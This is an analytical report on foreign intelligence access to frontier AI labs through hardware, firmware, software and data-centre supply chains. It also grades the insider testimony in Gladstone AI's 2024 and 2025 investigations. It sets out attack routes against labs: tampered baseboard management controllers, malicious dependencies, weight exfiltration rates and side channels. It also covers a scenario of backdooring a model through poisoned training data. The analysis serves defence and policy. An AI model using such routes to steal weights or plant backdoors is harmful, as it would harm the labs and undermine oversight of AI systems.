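# AI hardware and software supply chains as a route for foreign access to frontier labs

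## The supply chain of a frontier AI lab, and what a foreign service could gain from it

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that develop the most capable AI models. They rely on other firms to design and build most of their chips, assemble their servers, write much of their software and equip the data centers they use. These firms, with the people and services that link them, form a lab's supply chain. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), in guidance issued with seven foreign partner agencies, includes training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services in the supply chain.

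A supply-chain attack reaches its target by tampering with a product or service that the target gets from a supplier. At a frontier lab, a foreign intelligence service would most obviously want the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, because whoever copies them can run the model without paying to train it. The best-known public warnings about this danger come from two reports by the firm Gladstone AI, published in 2024 and 2025, which rely largely on interviews with unnamed insiders. Judging such warnings requires some knowledge of who handles each component and what it can access once installed.

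### One server, from design to repair

NVIDIA sells its current AI hardware by the rack. One Vera Rubin NVL72 rack holds 72 GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most of the computation in AI), 36 general-purpose processors, and the network cards, data processing units and switches that connect them.

NVIDIA's engineers design the GPU. *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, describes how designers turn high-level requirements into a model of the circuit's logic, then use specialised software to turn that model into a physical layout. They license some ready-made blocks of circuitry, called IP cores, from outside vendors. The design work takes a year or longer. A hardware trojan, meaning a malicious change to a chip's circuitry, could enter at this stage through an employee, a licensed block or the design software.

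The layout then goes to a fabrication plant, which for NVIDIA's leading chips is a TSMC plant in Taiwan. The plant prints the pattern onto silicon wafers in hundreds of steps, nearly all of them automated. The wafers usually go to another facility, where workers and machines cut them into chips, test the chips, seal the good ones in protective packages and test them again at extreme temperatures and voltages. NVIDIA lists two Taiwanese packaging and testing specialists, SPIL and KYEC, among its chip partners.

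Board and server assembly involves many more companies. NVIDIA names Foxconn, Pegatron, Quanta, Wistron and Inventec as manufacturing partners, and says over a million rack components come together in Taiwan from 25 factory sites. The whole production network for Vera Rubin covers more than 350 factories in 30 countries, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera Rubin ramps into full production for fall launch*.

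The machine also receives its firmware in these factories. Firmware is low-level software that is stored in a device and controls it, starting before the operating system and running beneath it. Eclypsium, which sells firmware monitoring and so has an interest in the claim, notes that one AI server can carry components from dozens of vendors, each with its own firmware. The most powerful firmware runs on the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer on the motherboard that manages the server remotely, even when the server is off. According to *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, a BMC can change start-up settings, install firmware updates and control how the machine boots. Malicious firmware can also survive reinstalling the operating system and replacing the disk.

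NVIDIA's hardware usually passes through other companies before a lab uses it. NVIDIA's direct customers include server makers, contract manufacturers, system integrators and distributors, and AI companies often use the hardware in a cloud provider's data centre. Freight and warehouse workers therefore handle it before the cloud provider's technicians and contractors install it. *Securing the Stack* (American Security Project, 2026) points out that no US federal rule requires background checks for people with access to AI data centres.

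The supply chain continues after installation. Guo and Tomlinson write that hardware at the largest sites fails daily and sometimes hourly. Every repair brings in a spare part and a person to fit it, and the failed board may go to a repair shop with data still in its memory chips. An operator that inspected every server on arrival would still have to monitor the parts and people coming in and the boards going out.

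### The software and the building

A lab continually receives new software over the network. The lowest layer consists of drivers, which let programs use the GPUs. NVIDIA supplies these drivers along with CUDA, its programming platform. Libraries such as PyTorch run above the drivers and provide the building blocks of a model, while more specialised libraries support training across thousands of GPUs. Engineers pack a program and everything it needs into a container, and a system such as Kubernetes distributes the containers among the machines.

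A dependency is a piece of outside software that a program needs in order to be built or run. Nearly every AI system, including commercial frontier models, has open-source dependencies that third parties maintain, according to *Supply chain*, a brief for the Atlantic Council (Brackett, 2026). Build tools turn source code into finished programs, so a change to a build tool can reach every copy of a program built with it. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) describes errors in the automated build system of TensorFlow, a library comparable to PyTorch, that would have let an attacker create malicious releases.

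A data center's power and cooling systems also have suppliers. Electricity from the utility passes through transformers, switchgear and power distribution units to reach the racks, and generators provide backup. Electronic controllers run the pumps and chillers that remove heat. Electrical manufacturers make this equipment, contractors install it, and service firms maintain it, sometimes remotely. The American Security Project says that few vendors sell power distribution units and cooling controllers, and that these vendors' own supply chains are opaque.

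### Four things an attacker may want

*Copying* means taking the weights or the lab's research. Frontier weights run to terabytes, whereas a person can memorise an important idea about training, and a good deal of source code fits on a memory stick. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which draws on 21 experts in cyber and hardware security, calls weights "uniquely defensible" because of their size.

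*Watching* means tracking over time what the lab is training, for whom, and how well it goes. This can take very little data. A BMC records temperature, power draw and fan speed, and a patient observer could infer from those readings when a large training run starts and stops. This is an example of a side channel, a leak of information through a device's power use, timing or emissions.

The difficulty of *altering* a model varies widely with the intended effect. Smith and Ingram list slower performance, floods of false alarms and lower accuracy among the effects an attacker might seek. Such crude damage requires little knowledge of the model. Making the model misbehave only on a chosen subject is harder, and a chip designer would have to plan it before anyone knew what the model would look like. Someone who can tamper with training data or training code is far better placed to do it.

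*Disabling* the site means stopping its work by damaging equipment or withholding it. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes an attack from the second Gladstone report that would cost as little as $20,000 and put a $2 billion data centre out of action for six months to a year. Gladstone redacted the details, so outsiders cannot check the estimate. Gladstone also warned that China might delay shipments of generators and transformers, which would hurt a lab without any tampering.

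Few components serve all four aims equally. The table gives a rough judgement based on what each can physically reach.

| Component | Copying | Watching | Altering | Disabling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU and its memory | Holds weights in use, but needs a way out | Possible | Crude damage is likelier than a chosen behaviour | Possible |
| BMC | Possible through the server it controls | Strong | Possible through the server it controls | Strong |
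| Network card, switch or optical link | Possible where traffic is unencrypted | Strong | Difficult | Strong |
| Driver, library or build tool | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Cooling or power controller | Only if its network connects to the servers | Rough activity levels | Very unlikely | Strong |
| Transformer or generator | Implausible | Implausible | Implausible | Strong |

The last row matters because public debate often conflates espionage with dependence on foreign suppliers. A power transformer has no contact with model weights. A tampered one could fail on command, and the lack of one could delay a site for months, but a lab worried about theft should check its servers and software first.

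BMCs also stand out because they sit on a management network that links whole groups of servers. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* says that one compromise in this management layer can spread across a cluster.

### What must hold before a tampered part gives access

Suppose a foreign service wants to copy weights by means of a tampered part. Five conditions must hold together.

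1. The attacker reaches the supplier.
2. The part goes to the right customer.
3. The part passes inspection.
4. The part can touch valuable data.
5. The part can send something out or receive a command.

A state can most easily gain access to a supplier whose factory is on its own soil, where it can pressure the owner or place an agent on the staff. IAPS considers components from China especially risky for this reason, but adds that products from elsewhere may also be susceptible.

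Getting the part to the right customer is hard. A change to a chip's design goes into every copy, so it will reach the lab but also thousands of other buyers, any of whom might find it. A change during shipping or repair can target one site if the attacker knows where the equipment is going. A worker on an assembly line may well not know, because distributors and cloud providers sit between the factory and the lab.

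Factory tests look for defects, but Guo and Tomlinson report that many defective chips pass them and go on to produce wrong results without warning. Since these tests miss accidental faults they were designed to catch, they might also miss a deliberate, well-hidden change, though this is an inference and would need a trial to confirm it.

A component's access to valuable data depends on where it sits in the system, as the table shows. Encryption limits that access further, since a network card that carries only encrypted traffic exposes little worth stealing.

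The biggest obstacle to stealing weights is getting them out. IAPS distinguishes three routes for exfiltration, the movement of stolen data out of the victim's systems. These are the main network, the separate management network, and covert channels, which are hidden signalling paths. One terabyte, or eight trillion bits, takes a little over two hours to send at a gigabit per second, about 93 days at a megabit per second, and some 250 years at a kilobit per second. Guo and Tomlinson mention that high-security sites can cap the rate at their gateways, which makes the theft take longer. A 256-bit encryption key, by contrast, takes only about a quarter of a second even at a kilobit per second. A slow implant is therefore poorly suited to stealing weights, but it works well for stealing a key or password that gives access to other systems.

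All the conditions must hold, so moderate odds for each make for low odds overall. If each had an even chance of holding once the earlier ones held (an invented figure), all of them would hold about 3 times in 100. This calculation somewhat understates the risk, because a state that controls a factory can meet the first condition with little effort, and it can tamper with many parts and needs only one to work. Sabotage also requires less than stealing data. A device meant to shut down a cooling system doesn't need to access data or send any out, and a short command or a date in its firmware is enough to trigger it.

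All five conditions have held at least once, on a small scale and in software. Smith and Ingram describe how, in December 2022, someone uploaded a malicious package to the main public index of Python software under the same name as a genuine PyTorch dependency, torchtriton. Python's installer downloaded the malicious copy instead of the genuine one, and the package then collected user names, system settings and files from people's home directories and sent them out. Smith and Ingram do not report that it reached a frontier lab or took any weights.

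### Origin, vulnerability, backdoor and compromise

Reports about foreign equipment often slide between four findings that need different proof. The BMC on a server's motherboard makes the differences plain.

A data-centre operator might learn that a Chinese company made the circuit board that holds the BMC. This would be unremarkable, since American technology companies regularly buy printed circuit boards from Victory Giant Tech, a Chinese manufacturer, according to American Security Project. The operator would then know the board's *origin*, which helps in judging whether a foreign government could put pressure on the supplier but doesn't show whether anyone has tampered with the board.

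A *vulnerability* is a flaw that an attacker could exploit, whether or not anyone put it there on purpose. A vulnerability in the BMC's firmware, for example, could let an outsider take control. One such flaw, CVE-2024-54085, affects BMC firmware from AMI, an American company, so the risk is not limited to foreign-made products. Cybersecurity News notes that the US cybersecurity agency CISA has added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. The listing is not evidence that AMI planted the flaw or that any particular lab was harmed.

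A *backdoor* is a hidden means of access that someone added deliberately, and intent is difficult to prove. A secret password in the firmware might be a spy's work or a testing aid that a developer forgot to remove. An investigator would look for code that conceals the password, or records of who added it and why.

A *proven compromise* requires evidence from a particular machine, such as firmware that differs from the maker's release or logs of an intruder's commands. The machine may have no backdoor or foreign parts, because an attacker can exploit an ordinary bug in a trusted product without having to bribe anyone in a factory.

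### Kinds of evidence

Seven kinds of evidence bear on the risk to frontier labs. Each is useful for one question, but people can easily read too much into it on others.

- Insider testimony, which is what current or former staff, or others with direct access, tell about an organisation: what have people on the inside seen or heard?
- Expert threat models: which attacks do informed people consider most feasible or most urgent?
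- Laboratory experiments: can a given attack work at all, under stated conditions?
- Vulnerability research: does a product that data centres use contain a flaw that someone could exploit?
- Recorded incidents: what have attackers already done, and to whom?
- Supplier records, the basis of a component's provenance: who made, handled and delivered this part?
- Technical inspection, including attestation, a cryptographically signed report by a device on the firmware it is running: does this particular machine match what its maker intended?

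## What insiders told the Gladstone investigations of 2024 and 2025

Gladstone AI, a small firm that briefs US officials on AI, collected the best-known insider testimony about foreign access to frontier labs. Its founders, the brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris, ran two investigations and named almost none of their sources. Some witnesses described what they had seen at work. Others repeated what someone had told them, or gave a professional opinion about what a capable spy agency could do. The difference matters because a retired intelligence officer can be an excellent judge of what China could steal without having seen a theft.

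### Two hundred interviews for the State Department

Jeremie Harris told VentureBeat, in *Money and politics continue to merge in AI safety*, that the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation commissioned the first investigation in October 2022. Gladstone completed the assessment in February 2024, according to its summary in beSpacific's *An Action Plan to increase the safety and security of advanced AI*, and released it that March as *Defense in Depth*. VentureBeat's reporter found it odd that a political fundraising group, Americans for AI Safety, launched the same day as the report. Harris said Gladstone had taken no outside funding.

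The brothers and their colleagues spoke with more than 200 people. VentureBeat's *Action plan long in the making provides policy guidelines* lists among them researchers and executives at frontier labs, cybersecurity experts, and national security officials from several countries. Harris said in GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction* that the team already knew many of the field's main contributors and looked for every important body of opinion, including lab leaders, worried researchers, and people who doubt that AI is especially dangerous. The team also visited universities in the United States and Britain. It held workshops where government specialists in weapons of mass destruction tried to find faults in its analysis and recommendations.

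These interviews are a sensible way to learn what informed people worry about, but they don't reliably measure how common a problem is, because the team chose its interviewees partly through personal contacts. Gladstone also asked about the dangers of AI in general, including its use as a weapon and its escape from human control, so we can't tell from the figure of 200 how many people discussed theft, let alone how many had witnessed one.

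Perrigo (2024), in *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says*, reported that the interviewees included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. He quoted Gladstone's statement that many technical staff privately considered their labs' defences too weak to resist a sustained campaign of theft by a sophisticated attacker. Technical staff are well placed to judge those defences. Gladstone added that attempts to take models would probably succeed unless the labs received direct government support, "if they have not already." This was Gladstone's own conclusion, and it left open whether any theft had happened. The four companies did not immediately reply to Perrigo.

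The brothers went further in June 2024, when they spoke to The Washington Times (2024). Jeremie Harris described lab staff taking their laptops to a nearby Starbucks to work. The team had also learned of people who ran experiments with AI models on laptops without proper supervision. Gladstone would not name the labs, to protect its sources.

In that interview, Edouard Harris told the newspaper about a conversation that an insider had relayed to Gladstone. A security official at a lab had told an AI worker that the lab wasn't concerned about Chinese theft, because no Chinese model resembling its own had appeared. The brothers pointed out that this reasoning was bad, since a spy agency has no reason to publish what it steals. However, the official's poor reasoning is not evidence that theft occurred.

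Edouard Harris nevertheless told the paper that American AI work was "just being stolen on a routine basis." The brothers repeated the claim in their 2025 report, this time attributing it to lab insiders who had supposedly told them that foreign states regularly stole leading model weights. That is much stronger than the cautious wording Perrigo quoted from 2024. The one insider they quote directly on the subject is a researcher voicing a suspicion that his colleagues shared. He described a running joke that his lab was "the leading Chinese AI lab", because China was "probably" spying on everything it did.

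The State Department told The Washington Times that Gladstone's assessment did not explicitly represent the government's views and was one of many sources it might consult. It also acknowledged that people in AI disagree about how serious and urgent the risks are. Google DeepMind replied that it takes security seriously, and the newspaper noted that the company had told members of Congress in 2023 that it was rethinking what it published because of China. OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond.

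### A second investigation without a named sponsor

The second report, *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), examines what a government-backed effort to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every task, would need to succeed. It takes no position on whether the government should start one.

Over 12 months, Gladstone's investigators interviewed more than 100 specialists. These included researchers and executives at leading labs, former cyber operatives who had worked on state hacking campaigns, special forces operators, intelligence professionals, and executives of companies that design and build data centres. In November 2024 the investigators toured a data centre that housed a large cloud company's AI equipment, accompanied by former special forces operators and intelligence professionals. They later spoke with people in charge of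 security at data centres that the cloud companies own and run themselves.

The second group of witnesses knew far more about breaking into buildings and networks than most AI researchers do. By asking them how they would attack a site, the brothers could learn about weaknesses that its operators had missed, but not how often anyone had tried to attack it. The public also has only the redacted version of the report, in which Gladstone randomised the length of each deletion so that readers cannot guess what it removed.

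Some press coverage called this second report government-sponsored, but the available evidence doesn't show that it was. The report names no sponsor. On the *Securing Superintelligence* episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Edouard Harris said the work began in the wake of *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay on the race to superintelligence by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He mentioned no client, though he did describe the earlier report as backed by the State Department. TIME called Gladstone a firm that consults for the US government, but that doesn't show that the government commissioned this report.

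The authors told TIME that an unredacted copy of the report had circulated inside the Trump White House, which did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. It remains unknown who paid for the report. Its circulation in the White House doesn't show who funded it, and Harris made his statement about outside funding in March 2024, before the second investigation began.

### Chinese parts, management chips and chip factories

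Data-centre operators told Harris and Harris that some of the components they need have no supplier outside China. Builders and operators also said the supply chains for their equipment were badly strained. These witnesses buy the equipment for a living, and their accounts establish where the parts come from and how hard they are to replace, but not that anyone had tampered with them. Harris and Harris cite a press report of hidden electronics in Chinese-made transformers, but they quote no witness who found any.

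*America's Superintelligence Project* identifies the baseboard management controller (BMC) as its main worry about servers. It calls the BMC a "soft underbelly" and objects that one Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes most of the world's BMC chips. Its account of what an attacker could do with a BMC relies on private communication with Seth Demsey, one of its few named sources, and the details are redacted. It also says ASPEED should be expected to be a Chinese target already. This is a reasonable guess about what a spy agency would want, but no witness in the public text reports a tampered ASPEED chip or a Chinese agent inside the company.

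Their argument about TSMC, which fabricates NVIDIA's leading chips, has a similar gap. They consider the company "likely heavily infiltrated" by Chinese spies and saboteurs, and cite lawsuits from 2003 and 2004 in which TSMC accused former employees of taking its trade secrets to SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker. If the accusations were correct, insiders could carry information out of TSMC, but secretly altering a chip design and getting it through testing is a different and harder job.

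The most sweeping statement about hardware came from a former intelligence official. In this person's view, the only guaranteed defence is to control the whole supply chain, from the mining of minerals to the final assembly and installation of every component. The reasoning behind it goes roughly as follows:

1. China manufactures many of the components in American data centres.
2. A state can alter components during manufacture, for spying or for sabotage.
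3. Screening equipment on arrival will not reliably catch a well-resourced state that controls much of the supply chain.
4. So a buyer can be certain of a part only after controlling every step in making it.

The argument depends mostly on its third step, which outsiders cannot check. Gladstone reports that sources described suitable sabotage techniques, but it redacted the feature that makes them so worrying. The official was also answering a question about certainty, having compared superintelligence with weapons of mass destruction and asked what standard of security such a weapon would require. The testimony doesn't cover what a lab would need to do to cut its risk by nine-tenths. Gladstone also concedes that perfect security is impossible and that a project would have to trade security against speed.

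Three other witnesses gave expert opinions on how far current sites fall short, but none described an actual break-in. Many people in AI security use a scale from the think tank RAND that runs from SL1 to SL5, where SL5 means protection against top-priority operations by the most capable states. A former operative of Israel's Mossad said that even people who understand cybersecurity underestimate how hard SL5 would be to reach. An AI security expert who often works with the labs thought that SL4 would take at least a year and a half to two years. A former military security specialist would not trust an AI chip against a hostile state unless the US NSA or CIA had helped to design it.

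The authors themselves saw a live attack that worked out the architecture of a small AI model (the arrangement of its layers and connections) solely from the power consumption of the hardware running it. Knowing the architecture can help a rival, but it does not provide the weights. The authors acknowledge the usual argument that such leaks are too slow for stealing weights, but consider it plausible that some hostile states can already steal them this way under certain conditions. Their reasons are in another redacted passage, and the demonstration alone supports only the weaker claim that power consumption can reveal a small model's architecture.

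### Compromised libraries

The main source on software was a cybersecurity specialist who had carried out hacking operations for a state. The specialist told Harris and Harris of "at least several incidents" in which libraries used by leading labs were compromised, either by foreign intelligence services or by accident.

The claim is believable, because a roughly similar incident happened in 2022, when the fake torchtriton package hit people who were installing a widely used AI library. But the specialist named no library, date or lab, and did not say whether he or she had investigated the incidents or read about them. The incidents may also have been accidents, which would not be evidence of a foreign operation. And a lab can use a library without ever installing the compromised version.

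Gladstone also says that hostile states have "almost certainly" found flaws in the labs' software that nobody else knows about. It names no such flaw and infers this from how capable these states are. It lists coding assistants, and the data used to train them, as other possible ways in. A former cyber operator from the Israeli military complained that nobody was trying to build a fully secure software stack for AI. The operator may well have been right about the labs they knew, but no single outsider could know what every lab was doing.

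The former Mossad operative most feared that China or Russia might gain the ability to change the data used to train an American superintelligence, and so plant a backdoor in the model. The operative was imagining a future attack, but the scenario is useful for thinking about suppliers because the attacker would not need access to the finished weights or have to exfiltrate anything.

### A cheap attack on an expensive building

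The claim that drew the most attention, about a $2 billion data centre and an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000, combines testimony from at least two people.

A former special forces operator who had run related operations in front-line conditions was assessing a data centre's security. The operator said that an attacker who already had the necessary parts could destroy a key component for under $20,000. Harris and Harris also report another attack, described by a former special forces operator, with a budget of under $30,000.

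The estimate of how long the shutdown would last came from the data centre's own security lead. When asked how long recovery from such a strike would take, he answered, "A year? Six months at least." He would know about the site's spare parts and suppliers, so the estimate is well informed, but it had not been tested. On The Cognitive Revolution, the brothers described the facility as worth $10 billion rather than $2 billion, and Edouard Harris said the weaknesses were present in basically all data centres. A single tour could not establish that, though the later interviews may have given him further grounds.

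The visible wording describes a strike on equipment at the site, not tampering with a part at the factory, so this is probably not a supply-chain attack. Suppliers matter afterwards, when the operator needs replacements. Many critical components are on back-order for several years, and China makes a good number of them. A cheap attack can therefore cause a long shutdown even if no component in the building had been tampered with.

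Gladstone's investigators told TIME about two attacks they had heard of from national security officials and data-centre operators. In one, an attacker stole intellectual property from a top American technology company's AI data centre. In the other, an attacker targeted a specific component at a similar site, and would have closed the whole facility for months if the attack had succeeded. If accurate, these accounts are more valuable than any estimate because they describe actual events. But they are at least second-hand, and TIME's article doesn't identify the companies, dates or culprits. It also leaves unclear whether the investigators' sources had dealt with the attacks or only heard about them.

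### Two flaws at OpenAI

A former OpenAI researcher gave Harris and Harris their most specific testimony about a lab. He said he had known of several critical vulnerabilities, including one that could give users access to the weights of the company's most valuable model. OpenAI's red team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, had discovered a second vulnerability and recorded it in internal documents and on Slack. The researcher believed it would have let any employee copy weights off the servers unnoticed.

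Together the flaws covered two of the hardest parts of a theft, reaching the weights and getting them out. The researcher said security teams and managers had received warnings about both, and that the flaws went unaddressed for months. He did not know whether anyone had fixed them since.

The researcher claimed to know about the first flaw himself, though the report doesn't explain how he found out. He learned of the second from others. He made his own technical assessment of what an attacker could have done with the two together, but did not claim that anyone had used them. Jeremie Harris later said on The Cognitive Revolution that the researcher had found both flaws himself while "just digging around". The written report is more careful and credits the red team with the second flaw.

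An OpenAI spokesperson told TIME that it was not entirely clear what the claims referred to, but that they appeared outdated and did not reflect the company's current practices. The spokesperson added that a board committee oversees a rigorous security programme, but did not confirm or deny that the flaws had once existed.

Nobody suggested that a supplier had introduced these flaws. But if any employee can copy weights unnoticed, so can someone who uses a tampered program to steal an employee's password.

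Harris and Harris concluded that most lab executives underestimate how effective foreign espionage can be. But in a footnote they printed another comment from a former OpenAI researcher, who thought that OpenAI's leaders understood the danger and did not care. In his view, stronger security would slow them down in the race to build powerful AI, while weak security would bring them a minor penalty at most. He called this a guess and said he had no direct knowledge of what the executives were thinking.

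He agreed that the company was vulnerable and thought China had probably penetrated it, but he disagreed about the executives' motives. Those motives affect which government measures would work. If executives underestimate the danger, intelligence officers may change their minds by briefing them. If they have weighed the danger and accepted it, briefings will achieve little, and the government would have to require better security or penalise firms that neglect it.

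### Has espionage already succeeded?

The 2025 report opens with the judgment that China has "almost certainly" penetrated every American frontier lab. Several witnesses addressed this question, and their accounts varied a good deal.

| Witness | What the witness said | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Former defence official with long counterintelligence experience | China has almost certainly penetrated all the labs severely | Professional judgement |
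| Former executive of the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office | If legislators knew how compromised one particular lab "might be", many would want to shut such work down | Judgement, and a hedged one |
| Former senior intelligence official | China obtained unpublished Google research and made it widely available to its university students | Reports non-public cases without saying how he or she learned of them |
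| Security specialists, including former NSA officers | Theft of a lab's weights, followed by sabotage, is the most likely outcome on the present course | Forecast |

The account of the Google research is the most informative because the official says that particular events took place, and an investigator with access to the records could confirm or refute this. The defence official's opinion also deserves some weight given the official's career, but an outsider cannot tell whether it rests on classified evidence about the labs or on general experience of how China operates.

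None of the witnesses in the table mentions a tampered chip, controller or library. Much of what Harris and Harris write about espionage at the labs concerns people. A senior researcher at one lab estimated that well over half of its researchers were born abroad and that a fairly high proportion were Chinese citizens. A former national security executive told a story about a power cut in Berkeley, during which Chinese students panicked because they had missed compulsory check-ins and feared that relatives at home would suffer for it. The executive heard it from counterintelligence staff, who heard it from a dormitory resident adviser.

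The story illustrates how a government might pressure people through their families. It doesn't show whether anyone at an AI lab has given in to such pressure, and Edouard Harris acknowledged on The Cognitive Revolution that the students were not working in sensitive areas. His brother said the people being coerced are harmed most, and cited the wartime internment of Japanese Americans as an example of the danger of taking such suspicions too far.

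People are also the easiest route out of a lab for secrets that are quick to explain. Current and former researchers generally told Gladstone that a single insight into training could make it ten times more efficient, and that one expert could explain such an insight to another in ten minutes. If so, a lab that inspected every server it bought could still lose some of its most valuable research through a short conversation.

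Greg Allen, who directs an AI centre at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, gave TIME an outside view. He pointed out that criminal gangs had already used hacking to get to NVIDIA's intellectual property, and that China's intelligence services are far more capable. This is a good reason to believe that a determined state could succeed against an AI company, but it doesn't confirm any of the cases that Gladstone's witnesses described.

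### What the authors wanted done

The first investigation's recommendations were broad. Harris summarized them for GZERO Media, saying that the government should calm the race between the labs, improve its ability to detect and respond to AI incidents, and develop safeguards at home and abroad.

The second report is much more specific about suppliers. Harris and Harris want the United States to make as many critical data-centre components as possible, including transformers, power supplies, cables, and networking and cooling equipment. They also want a simple BMC that outsiders can easily audit and that can replace ASPEED's in existing servers. The government could fund its development and commit to buying it. Until then, they say, buyers should require suppliers to disclose where their BMC chips come from and avoid relying on a single source of chips or firmware. For software, they would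 expand the military's process for approving programs to cover the libraries labs use, with enough staff to keep up with AI research.

They also want former special forces operators to examine the plans for new data centres before construction starts. Engineers could begin with a secure pod of eight GPUs, have professional attackers test it, and fix the flaws before building anything larger. The NSA should test the labs' defences, and the government should regularly brief the labs on foreign threats. Since no site can withstand every attack, the aim would be to make attacks difficult enough that an attacker leaves traces, so that the United States could identify the culprit and threaten to retaliate.

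Timing is a large part of Gladstone's case. Several teams were studying whether engineers could upgrade an existing data centre to the level of security Gladstone wants, and had provisionally concluded that they could not. Edouard Harris warned TIME that companies might end up with dozens of "stranded assets", meaning sites they had paid for but could never make secure enough.

These proposals need very different amounts of evidence. Gladstone says that simple additions costing a few hundred thousand dollars would block the cheapest versions of the attack on a $2 billion building. If the building has a useful life of five years, losing it for six months wastes about $200 million of the investment. A $300,000 fix would then pay for itself if it removed a risk of only about 1 in 670 over the building's life, so it would be worth buying even if the special forces operators were badly wrong about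 the odds.

Moving the manufacture of transformers, cables and chips to the United States would take years and cost far more. Whether that is justified as a defence against tampering should depend on how often states tamper with such parts, whether inspection catches it, and how much the first few domestic factories would reduce the risk. Gladstone's witnesses offered strong opinions on these questions but few cases that anyone else can examine. The shortage of spare parts is a better-supported reason to build some of the same factories, because operators described it when discussing the equipment they buy, and it holds even if no Chinese supplier has ever tampered with a part.

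## How insider testimony is gathered, protected and checked

Gladstone's witnesses may be right about much, but readers of the two reports cannot question them. Intelligence officers, journalists and detectives often face the same problem and have developed similar habits for deciding how far to believe a source.

### From first contact to publication

Investigators usually start with a few people they already know and ask each of them to suggest others. Harris and Harris drew on a network of insiders at labs and national security agencies with whom they had worked for four years. Some witnesses also came forward on their own. During a lab tour for the first report, a researcher took Jeremie Harris aside and asked him to recommend nationalising frontier AI research.

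Sources found through introductions tend to come from one circle of friends, so a careful investigator also looks for people who have no reason to agree with the first few. For questions about suppliers, the best witnesses would often be purchasing staff, firmware engineers and repair technicians, because they handle the parts.

The investigator and the witness should agree on anonymity before the interview, including whether the investigator may publish the witness's job, employer and exact words. The investigator still needs to know who the witness is and to confirm that he or she worked for that employer. Leaving out more details makes the witness safer but also makes the testimony harder to judge.

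Witnesses have good reason to fear being identified. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources*, a set of case studies from an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, describes a custom version of ChatGPT that OpenAI's security team reportedly built to find leakers. The team gave it access to internal Slack messages, emails and documents, then fed it news articles to work out which employees had seen the leaked information. That account came from a single anonymous source. Paraphrasing a quotation offers little protection against such a search if only a few employees knew the fact.

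The most useful interview question is "How do you know?" An engineer who says that a supplier's BMC firmware is compromised may have compared the firmware on a server with the maker's release and found extra code, which would be an observation. She may have heard it from a colleague, which would be hearsay, or she may think it likely because the supplier is badly run. She could make the same claim in all three cases, so a reader can't tell which applies unless the investigator asks and publishes the answer.

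After that, the investigator looks for a document or a second, independent witness. Two employees who heard a story from the same colleague count as one source. When a researcher harshly criticised the character of one lab's chief executive, Harris and Harris interviewed several other people who had dealt with the executive professionally, and most broadly agreed. This shows that the researcher's opinion was common among people who knew the executive, but it doesn't establish what the executive would do with more power.

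The company should then get a chance to reply, with enough detail to recognise the allegation and enough time to look into it. A reply can correct a mistake or supply a missing date. However, the company may work out from the questions who has been talking. Harris and Harris print no reply from OpenAI beside their account of its two security flaws, though TIME later published one.

The last step is redaction, which should remove what would help an attacker or expose a witness, but keep how the witness knew, when the events happened and how sure he or she was. The passage on BMCs in *America's Superintelligence Project* falls short of this. It describes a BMC's ordinary functions, which any engineer can check, but blacks out what an attacker could do with them. It cites a private communication with Seth Demsey without giving his job or saying what he had examined. Readers therefore know who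 the source is but not what the claim is, the reverse of the OpenAI flaws, where the witness is unnamed.

### Grading the source and the claim separately

Around the time of the Second World War, British naval intelligence introduced a grading system that NATO forces and many police services still use in some form. An analyst gives each report a letter for the source and a number for the information.

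| Letter | Reliability of the source | Number | Credibility of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

The letter depends mainly on the source's record, and the number on whether the information makes sense and fits what other sources say. A rumour that contradicts good photographs would get B5 if a trusted officer passed it on, and a habitual liar's story would get E1 if two independent witnesses confirmed it. F and 6 mean the analyst doesn't know, so F is not a worse grade than E.

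Analysts don't always judge the source and the claim separately. They tend to give matching grades, such as B2 and C3, because their opinion of a person affects how they judge what that person says. They also disagree about what "probably true" means. The system is still useful because it makes analysts give separate reasons for trusting the source and believing the claim.

### Three Gladstone claims, graded

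The Admiralty code grades a source's reliability with a letter and a claim's credibility with a number. Readers who have only Gladstone's public text must give almost all of its witnesses an F, meaning that their reliability cannot be judged, because the text includes nothing about how often they have been right before. The Harris brothers know who the witnesses are and could have published a letter for each without identifying anyone. Readers are better able to assign the numbers, especially after splitting each claim into its parts.

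| Claim | Grade | What would improve it |
|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI flaw could give users access to its most valuable model's weights | F3 | The bug report, or a colleague who saw the flaw independently |
| Another flaw let any employee copy weights unnoticed, and stayed open for months | F3 | The Slack messages and internal records that the researcher described |
| An attacker with the right parts could destroy a key data-centre component for under $20,000 | F3 | A costed plan that independent engineers review in private |
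| The site would then be shut for at least six months | F2 | Delivery times from suppliers of the replacement |
| China has penetrated every American frontier lab | F6 | Evidence of an intrusion at each lab |

The account of the OpenAI flaws is specific and plausible, but it comes from one person. He heard about the second flaw from others, which would normally make it the weaker claim, but it is easier to check than the first because OpenAI's red team had reportedly recorded it in writing. OpenAI's vague reply to TIME doesn't settle whether the account is accurate.

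Harris and Harris simplify the cost of the site attack as they repeat it. The operator gave a figure of under $20,000 on the condition of having the parts, and it is unclear whether that includes buying them. Harris and Harris then combine this figure with the $30,000 budget for what seems to be another attack, and give a range of $20,000 to $30,000. Near the end of the report, they mention only a $20,000 budget and omit the condition about the parts.

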